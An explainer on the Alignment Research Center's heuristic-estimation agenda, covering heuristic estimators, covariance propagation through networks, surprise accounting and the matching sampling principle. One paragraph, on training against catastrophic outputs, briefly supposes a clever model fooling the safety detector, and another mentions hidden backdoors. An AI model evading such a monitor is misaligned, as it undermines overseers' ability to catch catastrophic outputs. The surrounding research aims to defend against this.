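Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy with a proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator takes a precisely defined quantity *Y* and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, π₂, … and returns a number, which later papers write as G(*Y* | π₁, π₂, …). It returns a number even when there are no arguments. It has to accept several arguments at once because no single one is conclusive. If Alice finds a reason for a higher estimate and Bob finds a reason for a lower one, the estimator has to combine them.

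A good estimator should return *c* for any constant *c*, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer whatever the order of the arguments and however often they are repeated. It should also have these properties:

- **Linearity.** The estimate of *aX* + *bY* is *a* times the estimate of *X* plus *b* times the estimate of *Y*.
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone with a proof that *X* is at least 0 can turn it into a heuristic argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
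- **Presumption of independence.** If the arguments give no reason to think that *X* and *Y* are related, the estimate of *XY* is the product of the two estimates.

The last property is informal because nobody has defined what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related. The 2022 paper identifies no estimator with all six properties.

Linearity alone rules out some estimators, such as the midpoint between the best upper and lower bounds you can prove. Suppose *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint estimate is then 1/2 for each of *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*). These estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1.

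Christiano and his co-authors deliberately do not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1 and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. This can happen by bad luck or because someone chose arguments to mislead.

Random sampling also fits the definition of an estimator, so the researchers add an informal restriction to deductive estimators, which work from a quantity's definition. Gabriel Wu's Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), illustrates the difference. (This is not the Wu of the group-operation paper.) Suppose a circuit with 20 input bits, and so about a million possible inputs, outputs 1 on all 100 inputs someone has tried. Random sampling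 would put the circuit's average output near 1. A deductive estimator that started at 1/2 would raise its estimate to 1 for those 100 inputs, leave the rest at 1/2, and return an average of about 0.50005.

### A small circuit in full

Consider the circuit (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*), where *a*, *b* and *c* are independent random bits. Let *X* be the output of one AND gate and *Y* the output of the other, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each AND gate needs two random bits to be 1, so each is true a quarter of the time. For values of 0 and 1, *X* OR *Y* equals *X* + *Y* − *XY*, and therefore:

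> P(output is true) = 1/4 + 1/4 − E[*XY*]

Only E[*XY*], the probability that both gates are true, is missing. One can prove from the two probabilities of 1/4 alone that it lies between 0, if the gates are never true together, and 1/4, if each is true exactly when the other is. The output is therefore true between 1/4 and 1/2 of the time, and no proof from those facts alone can narrow the range. The presumption of independence instead gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for E[*XY*], and so 7/16 for the probability that the output is true.

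Now suppose someone points out that both gates use *a*. They are both true exactly when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1, which has a probability of 1/8. The covariance of *X* and *Y* is E[*XY*] − E[*X*] × E[*Y*] = 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16. Adding it to the presumed value of E[*XY*] lowers the estimate to 7/16 − 1/16 = 3/8, which is exact. (The midpoint of the provable range is also 3/8, but that is a coincidence.)

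| What goes into the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Each AND gate is true 1/4 of the time, proof only | between 1/4 and 1/2 |
| The same, presuming independence | 7/16 |
| The same, with the covariance of 1/16 | 3/8 (exact) |

Once someone has noticed the shared input here, a proof can also use it to reach 3/8. The two approaches give different results before anyone has found all the structure, and the difference grows with the size of the circuit. If four AND gates feed the OR, each combining *a* with a different bit, a proof from the gates' individual probabilities shows only that the output is true between 25% and 100% of the time. Presuming independence gives a poor estimate of 68%, since the true figure is 47%, but adding the covariance of every pair of gates brings the estimate to 46%.

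The remaining error comes from a relation among all four gates that no pair of them shows. Statisticians measure such relations with cumulants. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean and the second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is whatever remains of E[*XYZ*] after accounting for the means and covariances:

> κ(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = E[*XYZ*] − E[*X*]E[*Y*]E[*Z*] − E[*X*]Cov(*Y*, *Z*) − E[*Y*]Cov(*X*, *Z*) − E[*Z*]Cov(*X*, *Y*)

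The same approach extends to higher-order cumulants. Presuming independence sets every cumulant that links different variables to zero, and a heuristic argument can be a list of the ones worth calculating instead. For three of the AND gates above, the third-order cumulant is zero, and the lowest-order relation that the covariances miss is fourth-order.

### Carrying the estimate through a network

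For a neural network, the estimate can go layer by layer instead of gate by gate. Wu calls his version a deduction-projection estimator. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and alternates between deduction and projection. A deduction step works out exactly what a layer does to the current distribution. Deduction steps alone would give an exact final answer, but the resulting distribution is usually too complicated to keep, so a projection step replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family.

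Covariance propagation is the example Wu develops most fully. Its simple family is the multivariate Gaussians, which extend the bell curve to many variables. A list of means μ and a covariance matrix Σ describe each one completely. The Gaussian closest to a given distribution, as measured by KL divergence, has the same means and covariances, so the method only has to track those.

A linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix *A* and adds a vector *b*, takes a Gaussian to a Gaussian and needs no approximation:

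> new mean = *A*μ + *b*
>
> new covariance = *A*Σ*A*ᵀ

A ReLU cuts off the part of the bell curve below zero. For one neuron whose input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, let α = μ/σ, let φ be the height of the standard bell curve at a point and let Φ be the area under it to the left of that point. Then:

> E[ReLU(*x*)] = μΦ(α) + σφ(α)
>
> E[ReLU(*x*)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α)

The variance of the output is the second line minus the square of the first. The covariance between two ReLU neurons is harder to calculate, because it depends on an area under a two-variable bell curve that has no closed formula. Wu would calculate it numerically. The alternative is to apply the ReLUs one neuron at a time and project back to a Gaussian after each. This needs only simple formulas but makes more approximations.

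A made-up network with one input *x*, drawn from a standard bell curve, shows what the covariances contribute. Its first layer computes ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). By the formulas, each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. One of the two is always zero, so their product is always zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. The next neuron subtracts one from the other and applies another ReLU. The difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.159 = 1, so the estimated average output is 0.399. This estimate is exact because the difference equals *x*.

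If we assume that the two neurons are independent, the estimated variance of the difference is only 0.682 and the estimated average output is 0.329. Mean propagation is less accurate. It carries only the averages forward, so it puts the average input, 0, through every step and gets 0.

Covariance propagation can fail in a network just as small. Suppose the last neuron instead adds the two values, reverses the sign and applies a ReLU. The sum is |*x*|, so the ReLU's input is never positive and the neuron always outputs 0. Covariance propagation computes a mean of −0.798 and a variance of 0.363 for this input, but it replaces the true one-sided distribution with a bell curve that extends above zero, so it estimates an average output of 0.026. The error is small in absolute terms, but it could matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a neuron ever fires.

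Where the bell curve is accurate, the method can estimate the effect of events too rare to appear in a sample. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(*x* − 10) gives a non-zero output about once in 10²³ inputs. In any feasible sample, it would look the same as a neuron that always outputs zero, but the formula above gives its average output directly.

Cumulant propagation extends the method to higher orders. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8 million covariances and more than 11 billion third-order cumulants, so someone has to choose which ones to track. The 2022 paper treats that choice as the argument, since it gives the estimator advice about which correlations matter. The paper still considers cumulant propagation inadequate as a general solution because it often returns impossible values, such as a probability below 0 or above 1. Wu also notes that beyond covariances, cumulant propagation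 is no longer a projection onto a simpler set of distributions.

### Errors that nobody should be able to predict

The properties in the 2022 paper leave a lot of freedom in how an estimator combines arguments. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a further condition in probability theory in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. A conditional expectation, E[*X* | *A*], is the average of *X* over the outcomes in which *A* happens, and the best guess of someone who knows only that *A* happened. A heuristic estimate is likewise the best guess of someone who has done only the calculations in the arguments, although the quantity being estimated has one fixed value.

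The running example adds up the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimate for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, so the estimate for the total is 90. A calculation showing that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises the total estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true total, 78.

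Before each calculation, nobody should be able to tell which way the estimate will move. If they could, they should have moved it already. In probability theory this is the law of iterated expectations, and for estimators it becomes:

> G( G(*Y* | Π) | Π′ ) = G(*Y* | Π′), where Π′ is part of the set of arguments Π

Given only the digit of √101, the best prediction of the estimate after two digits should be 90.5. A stronger version, error orthogonality, also requires that no other estimate available at the time help predict the error.

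These conditions concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, so a programmer could satisfy the first by adding a special rule for expressions that contain G, but this would achieve nothing. The conditions also don't help with the simple quantities one would want to test a new estimator on.

The 2024 paper therefore tries a version without the nesting, called accuracy. It takes a whole distribution *D* of similar expressions *Y*, an estimator *f*, and some predictor *X* that is easy to compute. The estimator is *X*-accurate if:

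> E[ (*Y* − *f*(*Y*)) × *X* ] = 0, averaging over expressions drawn from *D*

An estimator is *X*-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of *X* to the estimate cannot reduce its average squared error. For example, let *Y* be 2*c*₁ + 3*c*₂, with *c*₁ and *c*₂ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and let the estimator be 3*c*₂. Its error, 2*c*₁, averages zero and is uncorrelated with the estimate, but it is correlated with *c*₁. The estimator is therefore not *c*₁-accurate, and anyone who can compute *c*₁ can improve it.

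One way to combine two heuristic arguments is to find the best weighted sum of their estimates by linear regression. The result is accurate with respect to both. But the regression requires the correlation between the estimates, which can be extremely hard to calculate.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the average product of several correlated Gaussian variables. They chose products because the average of a sum is already the sum of the averages. For four variables with mean zero, the average product is a sum of three terms, one for each way of splitting the variables into pairs. For twenty variables, there are more than 650 million terms. A heuristic argument estimates the average product by adding up a subset of the terms that is quick to sum. The correlation between two such arguments is the number of terms they share. The paper proves that counting these shared terms is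 #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle, which no known algorithm does quickly.

The proof rules out only weighted sums, but the researchers conjecture that no other fast way of merging the two arguments is accurate either. They do have a fast randomised method that is approximately accurate when the arguments don't overlap too much.

The paper's other test case is the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. Combining three simple predictors by regression gave an accurate estimator, but it sometimes returned negative numbers for matrices with all positive entries, whose permanents can't be negative. A more natural formula avoided this mistake but was not accurate. Requiring accuracy would therefore accept the first estimator and reject the more sensible second one, and the paper concludes that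 accuracy is unlikely to work as a definition of a sensible estimator.

It leaves open whether any other way to formalize unpredictable errors would work better. In his thesis, Wu treats a universal estimator as an aspiration and instead builds estimators for particular kinds of network.

### An estimate for the Max-of-K network

Wu (2024), *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, estimates how well a one-layer attention-only transformer identifies the largest of ten numbers with 64 possible values, the task in the compact-proof experiments. According to ARC, the draft very roughly mirrors the cubic proof but approximates the error terms that the proof has to bound.

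For each possible largest number *v*, the calculation goes as follows:

1. It fixes the last token as well. From the QK circuit it then reads off the attention score of the largest number and how the score of a randomly chosen other number is distributed.
2. It works out how much attention the largest number gets after the softmax. This is *X*/(*X* + *Y*₁ + … + *Y*₉), where *X* is *e* to the power of the largest number's score and the *Y*s are the same for the other nine. The calculation treats all ten as independent and then averages over the possible last tokens.
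3. For each of the 64 logits, it adds up the contributions from the largest number, the nine others, the direct path and the last position, again as if they were independent.
4. It converts the logits into the probability that the network gives to *v*, and takes the average.

The final estimate is the average over all *v*, weighted by how often each is the largest. Throughout, Wu represents a distribution by ten numbers, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. To combine two distributions, he evaluates all 100 pairs, sorts the results and groups them into ten new averages. With one average instead of ten, this would be mean propagation.

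The independence assumption is false in places. The ten inputs in Wu's set-up are all different, so the nine smaller numbers constrain one another. Their shares of attention must also add up to the share that doesn't go to the largest number. Wu accepts these errors because tracking the dependencies would take far more work.

The cubic proof assumes the worst case for a sequence's fillers and positions, while Wu's calculation uses their full distribution, so a bad case counts only as often as it should occur. The computation for both grows with the cube of the number of tokens, and Wu's takes about three seconds. Wu's estimate is more accurate because it drops the guarantee, not because it does more computation.

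On Wu's trained network, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value 0.99990, a much smaller gap than the cubic proof leaves:

| | Numbers in the sequence | Result | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic estimate, one network | 10 | 99.992% | 99.990% |
| Cubic proof, average of 151 networks | 4 | at least 95.3% | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof, average of 151 networks | 10 | at least 91.4% | between 99.5% and 99.9% |

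The rows measure slightly different things. Wu estimated soft accuracy, the average probability the network assigns to the right answer, while the proofs bound how often the network ranks the right answer first. He also left out sequences with repeated numbers, which make up about half of all ten-number sequences. These differences could explain small discrepancies, but hardly a gap of more than eight percentage points between the proved bound and the true accuracy.

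Still, a near-perfect match on a near-perfect network is a weak test, because almost any reasonable calculation that recognises the algorithm will return a number close to 100%. The estimate also understates the network's 0.01% shortfall by about a fifth. Wu ran a harder test on 100 copies of the network, damaged by adding random noise to every parameter. Across these copies, the estimates followed the true soft accuracy but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more bins consistently lowered the estimates.

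Wu was "somewhat satisfied" with this. He argued that he had not tuned the method to get good results, since it has few parameters to adjust and he did not use its performance to decide how to change it. But the estimate mostly erred by making damaged networks look better than they were, which is the worse direction for a safety case. Even a weak proved lower bound can't overstate performance. The calculation also doesn't indicate how large its error is. Wu measured the error by running each damaged network on 10,000 random inputs, which gives soft accuracy to within about half a percentage point.

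## How can the quality of a heuristic explanation be measured?

A heuristic estimate can be accurate without reflecting much understanding, so accuracy alone can't measure its quality. Proofs are judged by their length, measured as an amount of computation, and their tightness, measured as a fraction, but there is no set rate for trading one against the other. In June 2024, Jacob Hilton of ARC proposed surprise accounting, which gives a heuristic explanation a single score.

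The score is in bits. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so one fair coin landing heads is 1 bit, ten heads in a row are 10 bits, and a certainty is 0. The score adds two amounts:

> total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of bits of coincidence it relies on, or roughly how many free parameters it has. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts it. An explanation is better when the sum of these two quantities is lower.

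### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight inputs, made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each a tree of seven gates (four, then two, then one), and a final gate combines the two results. Any wire into a gate may be negated. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so 256 TRUE outputs carry 256 bits of surprise, the same as 256 heads in a row.

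The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR. It could equally have been an AND, so specifying this takes 1 bit. An OR gate is FALSE only when both its inputs are, so on random inputs it is TRUE three quarters of the time. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs, including the two wires into the final gate. In each of the eight pairs in the first layer, exactly one wire has a NOT. In each of the other seven pairs, both wires have one or neither does. Each of these 15 matches had even odds, so the explanation now takes 16 bits.

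How much this reduces the surprise depends on how the two halves are correlated. First-layer counterparts always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If they then pass through an AND in one half and an OR in the other, the results are still exact opposites. If both gates are of the same type, the opposition vanishes, because an AND of two random bits and an AND of their opposites agree for two of the four combinations and disagree for the other two. With no pattern in the gate types noticed so far, each case counts for half, and the correlation halves at every layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125 at the last gate. Both inputs to the OR are then FALSE with probability 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 22%, which makes the output TRUE 78.125% of the time. The fifteen bits of explanation remove barely more than fifteen bits of surprise, lowering the remaining surprise to 91.17 bits and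 the total to 107.17.

The last observation is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. We now know that the bottom half is the negation of the top half, and anything OR its own negation is TRUE, so no surprise remains.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
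|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Hilton had reason to think that nobody could improve on 23 bits, because he had built the circuit. He chose the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, copied that half in negated form, and joined the two with an OR. Guaranteeing TRUE this way means fixing 23 yes-or-no choices: 7 gates and 14 possible NOTs in the bottom half, the type of the final gate, and the match between its two input wires. A random circuit would satisfy all of them about once in 8.4 million tries.

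More generally, ARC argues that if an explanation's total surprise equals the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which introduces a set of tiny trained networks as test cases, later used this condition to define fully understanding a network.

### What a single unit allows

The surprise of an explanation corresponds to proof length, and the surprise that remains corresponds to bound tightness. The unexplained circuit has 256 bits of surprise, which matches the number of cases a brute-force proof would have to check. Running all 256 inputs and using the results as the explanation would move those bits from the remaining surprise to the surprise of the explanation, because each check has a surprising outcome, and the total would still be 256.

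For proofs, Gross preferred to score depth and faithfulness separately. Surprise accounting adds its two terms into one total, so an extra bit of detail is worth including if it removes more than one bit of surprise. The totals can be used to rank explanations such as the OR gate alone and the OR gate with the NOT pattern, though those two differ by less than a tenth of a bit.

A lookup table can be a good enough explanation by this measure. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts. A table of them takes 1,000 bits and leaves nothing unexplained, and ARC would accept it if no other explanation had a lower total of length and unexplained behaviour. If the network uses a rule instead, an explanation based on that rule may be far shorter, and the table is then a poor explanation even though it is accurate.

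Statisticians have long scored models in a similar way. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises a model for each parameter and for fitting the data badly. Converted to bits, it is:

> (*k*/2) × log₂ *n* + log₂(1/*L*)

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of data points and *L* the probability the fitted model gives to the data. With 256 data points, the penalty is 4 bits per parameter. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model is likewise the one that minimizes the sum of its complexity and the entropy remaining in the data.

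MDL selects the best model of a dataset, so for 256 inputs all labelled TRUE it would pick a circuit that ignores its inputs. Surprise accounting is instead used to explain why a given circuit always outputs TRUE. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* applies MDL to trained networks by approximating each network's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce it. This complexity rises and then falls as the networks go from memorising to generalising. It is a property of the network and doesn't measure the quality of an explanation of how the network works.

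A computer can minimise a score in one unit. This matters because ARC expects that an explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and too hard for people to read and judge. In 2024 ARC sketched a method that uses the score instead. Researchers would write a generic explanation with adjustable parts, like the "same" and "different" labels on the pairs of wires, and tune those parts by gradient descent (the small repeated adjustments that also train networks) to make total surprise as low as possible. ARC expected to have to do this while the network was training, to take account of how it had been optimised, including any hidden backdoors.

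### Where the bits come from

The final OR counts as 1 bit because of an assumption about what the gate might have been. Hilton in effect compares the circuit with others in which every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR and every wire has an even chance of a NOT. If four types of gate had been equally likely, the OR would have counted as 2 bits. One could also add about 4 bits for specifying which of the 15 gates is meant, or some bits for stating the rule that the NOT pattern follows. The circuit doesn't determine which of these counts is right.

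For this circuit the choice matters little, because none of these changes would close the gap between 107 and 23 bits, though they could close the one between 107.25 and 107.17. But a trained network has no obvious set of alternatives to compare it with. They could be random weights or the weights that the same training procedure tends to produce, and a feature that is surprising compared with the first may be routine compared with the second. Surprise accounting therefore shares a problem with the accuracy condition for heuristic estimators, covered in the previous section, which also needs a distribution of similar cases.

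The remaining surprise also depends on how many observations we choose to count. Suppose someone had tried only *n* of the 256 inputs and seen TRUE each time. Pointing out the final OR would give a total of 1 + 0.415*n* bits, against 23 for the full pattern. The OR alone has the lower total up to 53 inputs. From 54 onwards the full pattern has the lower total, and it then predicts TRUE for every input not yet tried. This is attractive because in practice nobody would know beforehand that the behaviour holds everywhere. But a network whose inputs are real numbers has no natural total number of inputs like the 256 here.

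For trained networks, ARC instead asks how surprising the network's actual accuracy is, given the estimate and its uncertainty. Wu's Max-of-K estimate doesn't include an uncertainty, so it can't be scored this way as it stands.

The circuit is also an easy case because its best explanation is a proof. The example therefore doesn't show that the score works when the best available explanation still treats something as random, which is where heuristic explanations are most needed. ARC points out that the best explanation need not be a proof in general, for example if the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function.

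### Scores for trained networks

ARC has calculated a total for at least one trained network, a very small one with 10 weights. The network reads two numbers in sequence into a memory of two neurons. Its task is to give the position of the second-largest number, which is the smaller of the two. It fails about once in 13,000 tries.

The network answers according to the difference between its two logits. The researchers showed that the plane of possible inputs (*x*₀, *x*₁) divides into six wedges, and that in each wedge the difference is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, with positive numbers *a*₀ and *a*₁ that vary from wedge to wedge. The right answer switches along the diagonal where *x*₀ = *x*₁. Two wedges contain the diagonal, and there *a*₀ and *a*₁ have to be almost equal. In the other four it is enough that the correct one is larger. The tally is:

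- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights connecting the neurons to each other is above or below 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in each of the four wedges away from the diagonal
- 22 bits for *a*₀ and *a*₁ agreeing to about one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two.

These come to about 40 bits. Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation also gives the error rate. The network is wrong between its dividing line and the true diagonal, a sliver that covers about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000.

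ARC says that 40 bits "plausibly" matches the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC can't be more definite because nobody can count the bits of optimisation in a training run the way Hilton could count his own choices. The only firm upper limit is the size of the weights, which would be 320 bits if each takes 32. The signs are also arguably worth one bit less than counted, because swapping the two neurons gives an equivalent network with a different pattern of signs, so two patterns would have served equally well.

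Checking wedge by wedge would not count as understanding in a deeper network, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth and the surprise of checking them all would soon far exceed the number of bits in the weights. For a network with 32 weights and an accuracy of 98.5%, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure.

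The researchers next looked closely at a network with 432 weights, for which they do not yet have an explanation the method can score. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. Several of these track the largest number seen so far with one position left out. They also built a network by hand on this principle that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they could not match most of the trained neurons to the hand-built ones, and they could not account for how their approximation errors add up. Total surprise can't be calculated for a partial understanding like this, however insightful, because it doesn't give an adequate estimate of accuracy.

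Outside ARC, the interpretability library *candle-mi* has a module for these networks called "surprise accounting", but it doesn't count bits. It runs a network on random inputs and reports how often the network's answers match those of a user-supplied predictor. The built-in predictor solves the task correctly without using the weights, so it would agree perfectly with a perfect network. The explanation "it computes the maximum" has the same weakness, which surprise accounting is meant to avoid by also counting the bits in the explanation.

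### ARC's later measures

ARC still treats surprise accounting as its standard for full understanding but says it is "less focused on this". In practice, ARC measures an estimate by its mean squared error for a given amount of computation and compares that with random sampling, which is the comparison behind its matching sampling principle. This measure is easier to work with and closer to the applications ARC cares about. It also looks like an easier goal than full understanding, though ARC would call even matching random sampling a major breakthrough for the 432-weight network. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest for better estimates of random MLPs.

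Comparing error with computation also takes into account the amount of computation, which surprise accounting ignores. A calculation adds surprise only if its result is surprising, so a very long calculation with an expected result adds no bits. Describing a network by the shortest program that produces it has the same problem. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any training data. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed specifies the network completely, but running that program would mean repeating the training. One suggestion is to supplement the short program with a series of longer ones that run faster.

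That 2026 account of the agenda, written by one ARC researcher, doesn't mention surprise accounting. His best guess is that people should describe a network's structure through some form of compression, using ideas from Kolmogorov complexity and a related measure called sophistication. Kolmogorov complexity counts noise as well as structure, so a random string has a high complexity even though "it's random" tells you everything important about it. Sophistication counts only the structure. It is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set containing the object, where picking the object out of that set takes only random-looking bits. For Hilton's circuit, the set could be all circuits whose bottom half negates the top, and the random bits would be the choices he made by chance in the top half.

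Neither quantity can be computed in general, because both involve a search over all possible programs. ARC would need versions that limit how long a program may run. The researcher calls this part of the agenda half-baked and says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

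## Can estimates made from a network's structure beat random sampling?

Estimates made from a network's structure can beat random sampling for some problems with random parameters, including wide, not too deep networks with random weights. ARC made this question the centre of its research in 2025. Before then, it wanted good estimates of mathematical quantities but had no benchmark for when an estimate was good enough. Random sampling provides one, and researchers can test whether an estimate meets it by experiment or proof.

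Random sampling is a much harder baseline to beat than checking inputs one by one, the baseline for compact proofs. Running the four-number Max-of-K network on 10,000 inputs can prove a lower bound on its accuracy of at most 0.06%, but running any network on 10,000 random inputs gives an estimate of its accuracy with a typical error of half a percentage point or less. Gabriel Wu's heuristic estimates for damaged Max-of-K networks had larger errors than that.

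### Where sampling is weakest

ARC's interest in sampling comes from a simple plan for training a model until it almost never produces a catastrophic output. A developer builds a detector, perhaps out of other AI models, that labels each output as catastrophic or not. The developer then searches for inputs that make catastrophes as likely as possible, while training the model to make them as unlikely as possible on those same inputs. Both steps need an estimate of how probable a catastrophe is. (A clever model might also fool the detector. ARC hopes to handle that separately, by flagging outputs that pass the detector for an unusual reason.)

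ARC gives an example of how structure could help. Suppose the detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model and the detector shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in total, and possibly fewer if someone also understands why each condition holds.

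The reduction in runs depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they coincided once in a billion inputs, the estimate would be a billion times too low, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimator with a suitable explanation can always do at least as well as sampling for the same computation. In the statement below, *M* is a network architecture and θ is its weights. The network takes a random input *x* and a second input *c*, called the context. The explanation π can be at most a constant multiple of the size of θ, and ε sets how accurate the estimate has to be. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, such that for every ε:

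1. G runs in time O(1/ε² × the time for one run of the network).
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no worse than sampling's:

> E_*c*[ (G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])² ] ≤ ε² × E_*c*[ Var_*x*(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)) ]

3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. For example, ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output's variance is 0.25, so the squared error can be at most 0.000025, which is a typical error of half a percentage point.

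The context prevents the estimator from copying its answer out of the explanation. In ARC's first version of the principle, the network had only the input *x*, so the explanation could state the network's average output. With a context of 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages to estimate, too many for an explanation about the size of the network to list. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts because a context might, for instance, be the code of a program that the network runs. Accuracy on every context would then require predicting even the most awkward program without an explanation of that program.

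ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but loosely, a mechanistic estimator is deductive in the sense explained earlier. ARC gives the example of a function of *n* bits whose average output is 0 according to a simple heuristic argument, but which returns 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator runs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ. ARC believes that if the function always returns 1, there is a short explanation of this, but the estimator should not return 1 until it is given that explanation. As a rule of thumb, ARC suggests checking whether a method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, though it says this test is not entirely correct.

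### Why ARC believes it

Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a simple heuristic estimates 50%. Running the circuit on about 10,000 random inputs would reveal the difference. If the 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were unrelated to each other, a gap of one percentage point would be practically impossible, so something in the circuit must account for it.

ARC considers two possibilities. In the first, several gates use the same inputs, which creates correlations that an explanation can describe. In the second, the output depends on only the first 10 bits and happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. Given those 10 bits as the explanation, the estimator would run all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer.

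The second possibility also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the cases and count each of the others as 0.5. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The improvement is modest because structure can't help with the random part of the circuit. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere would easily beat sampling on trained networks, which have far more structure.

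Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call the conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of different strategies. Their evidence comes from a much simpler setting. All of them worked at ARC.

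### Products of random factors

ARC began with problems whose parameters are all random. In the notation above, the random parameters are the context and θ is empty, so an explanation has nothing to describe. These problems therefore test whether an estimator can match sampling, but not the part of the conjecture about explanations. ARC studies them as the base case for trained networks, which also start out with random weights.

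ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers three such problems:

- **Halfspaces.** Cut a space of *n* dimensions with *k* random planes through its centre, and pick one side of each. What fraction of all directions is on the chosen side of every plane? This is also the probability that all *k* neurons of a one-layer ReLU network are active.
- **#3-SAT.** A random formula has *k* clauses, each of which is an OR of three variables or their negations. How many ways of setting the variables make every clause true?
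- **Permanents.** In a random square matrix of 0s and 1s, how many ways are there to pick a 1 from every row without using any column twice?

Each answer is, up to a constant, the average of a product of simple random factors. If we presume the factors are independent, our first guess is the product of their averages. Half of all directions are on the chosen side of any one plane, so the guess for k halfspaces is 1/2ᵏ. A clause fails for one in eight settings of its three variables, so the guess for #3-SAT with k clauses is that (7/8)ᵏ of all settings satisfy every clause.

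To improve on these guesses, ARC multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the running product after each step. For halfspaces, it replaces the running product with the best-fitting polynomial of degree *d*, where *d* is the largest whole number with *n*ᵈ ≤ 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, a budget of a million runs allows a cubic. A polynomial of degree zero would reproduce the guess of 1/2ᵏ, and the higher terms account for the angles between the planes. More generally, ARC uses the distribution of the remaining factors to decide which parts of the running product will probably affect the final average most, and keeps those.

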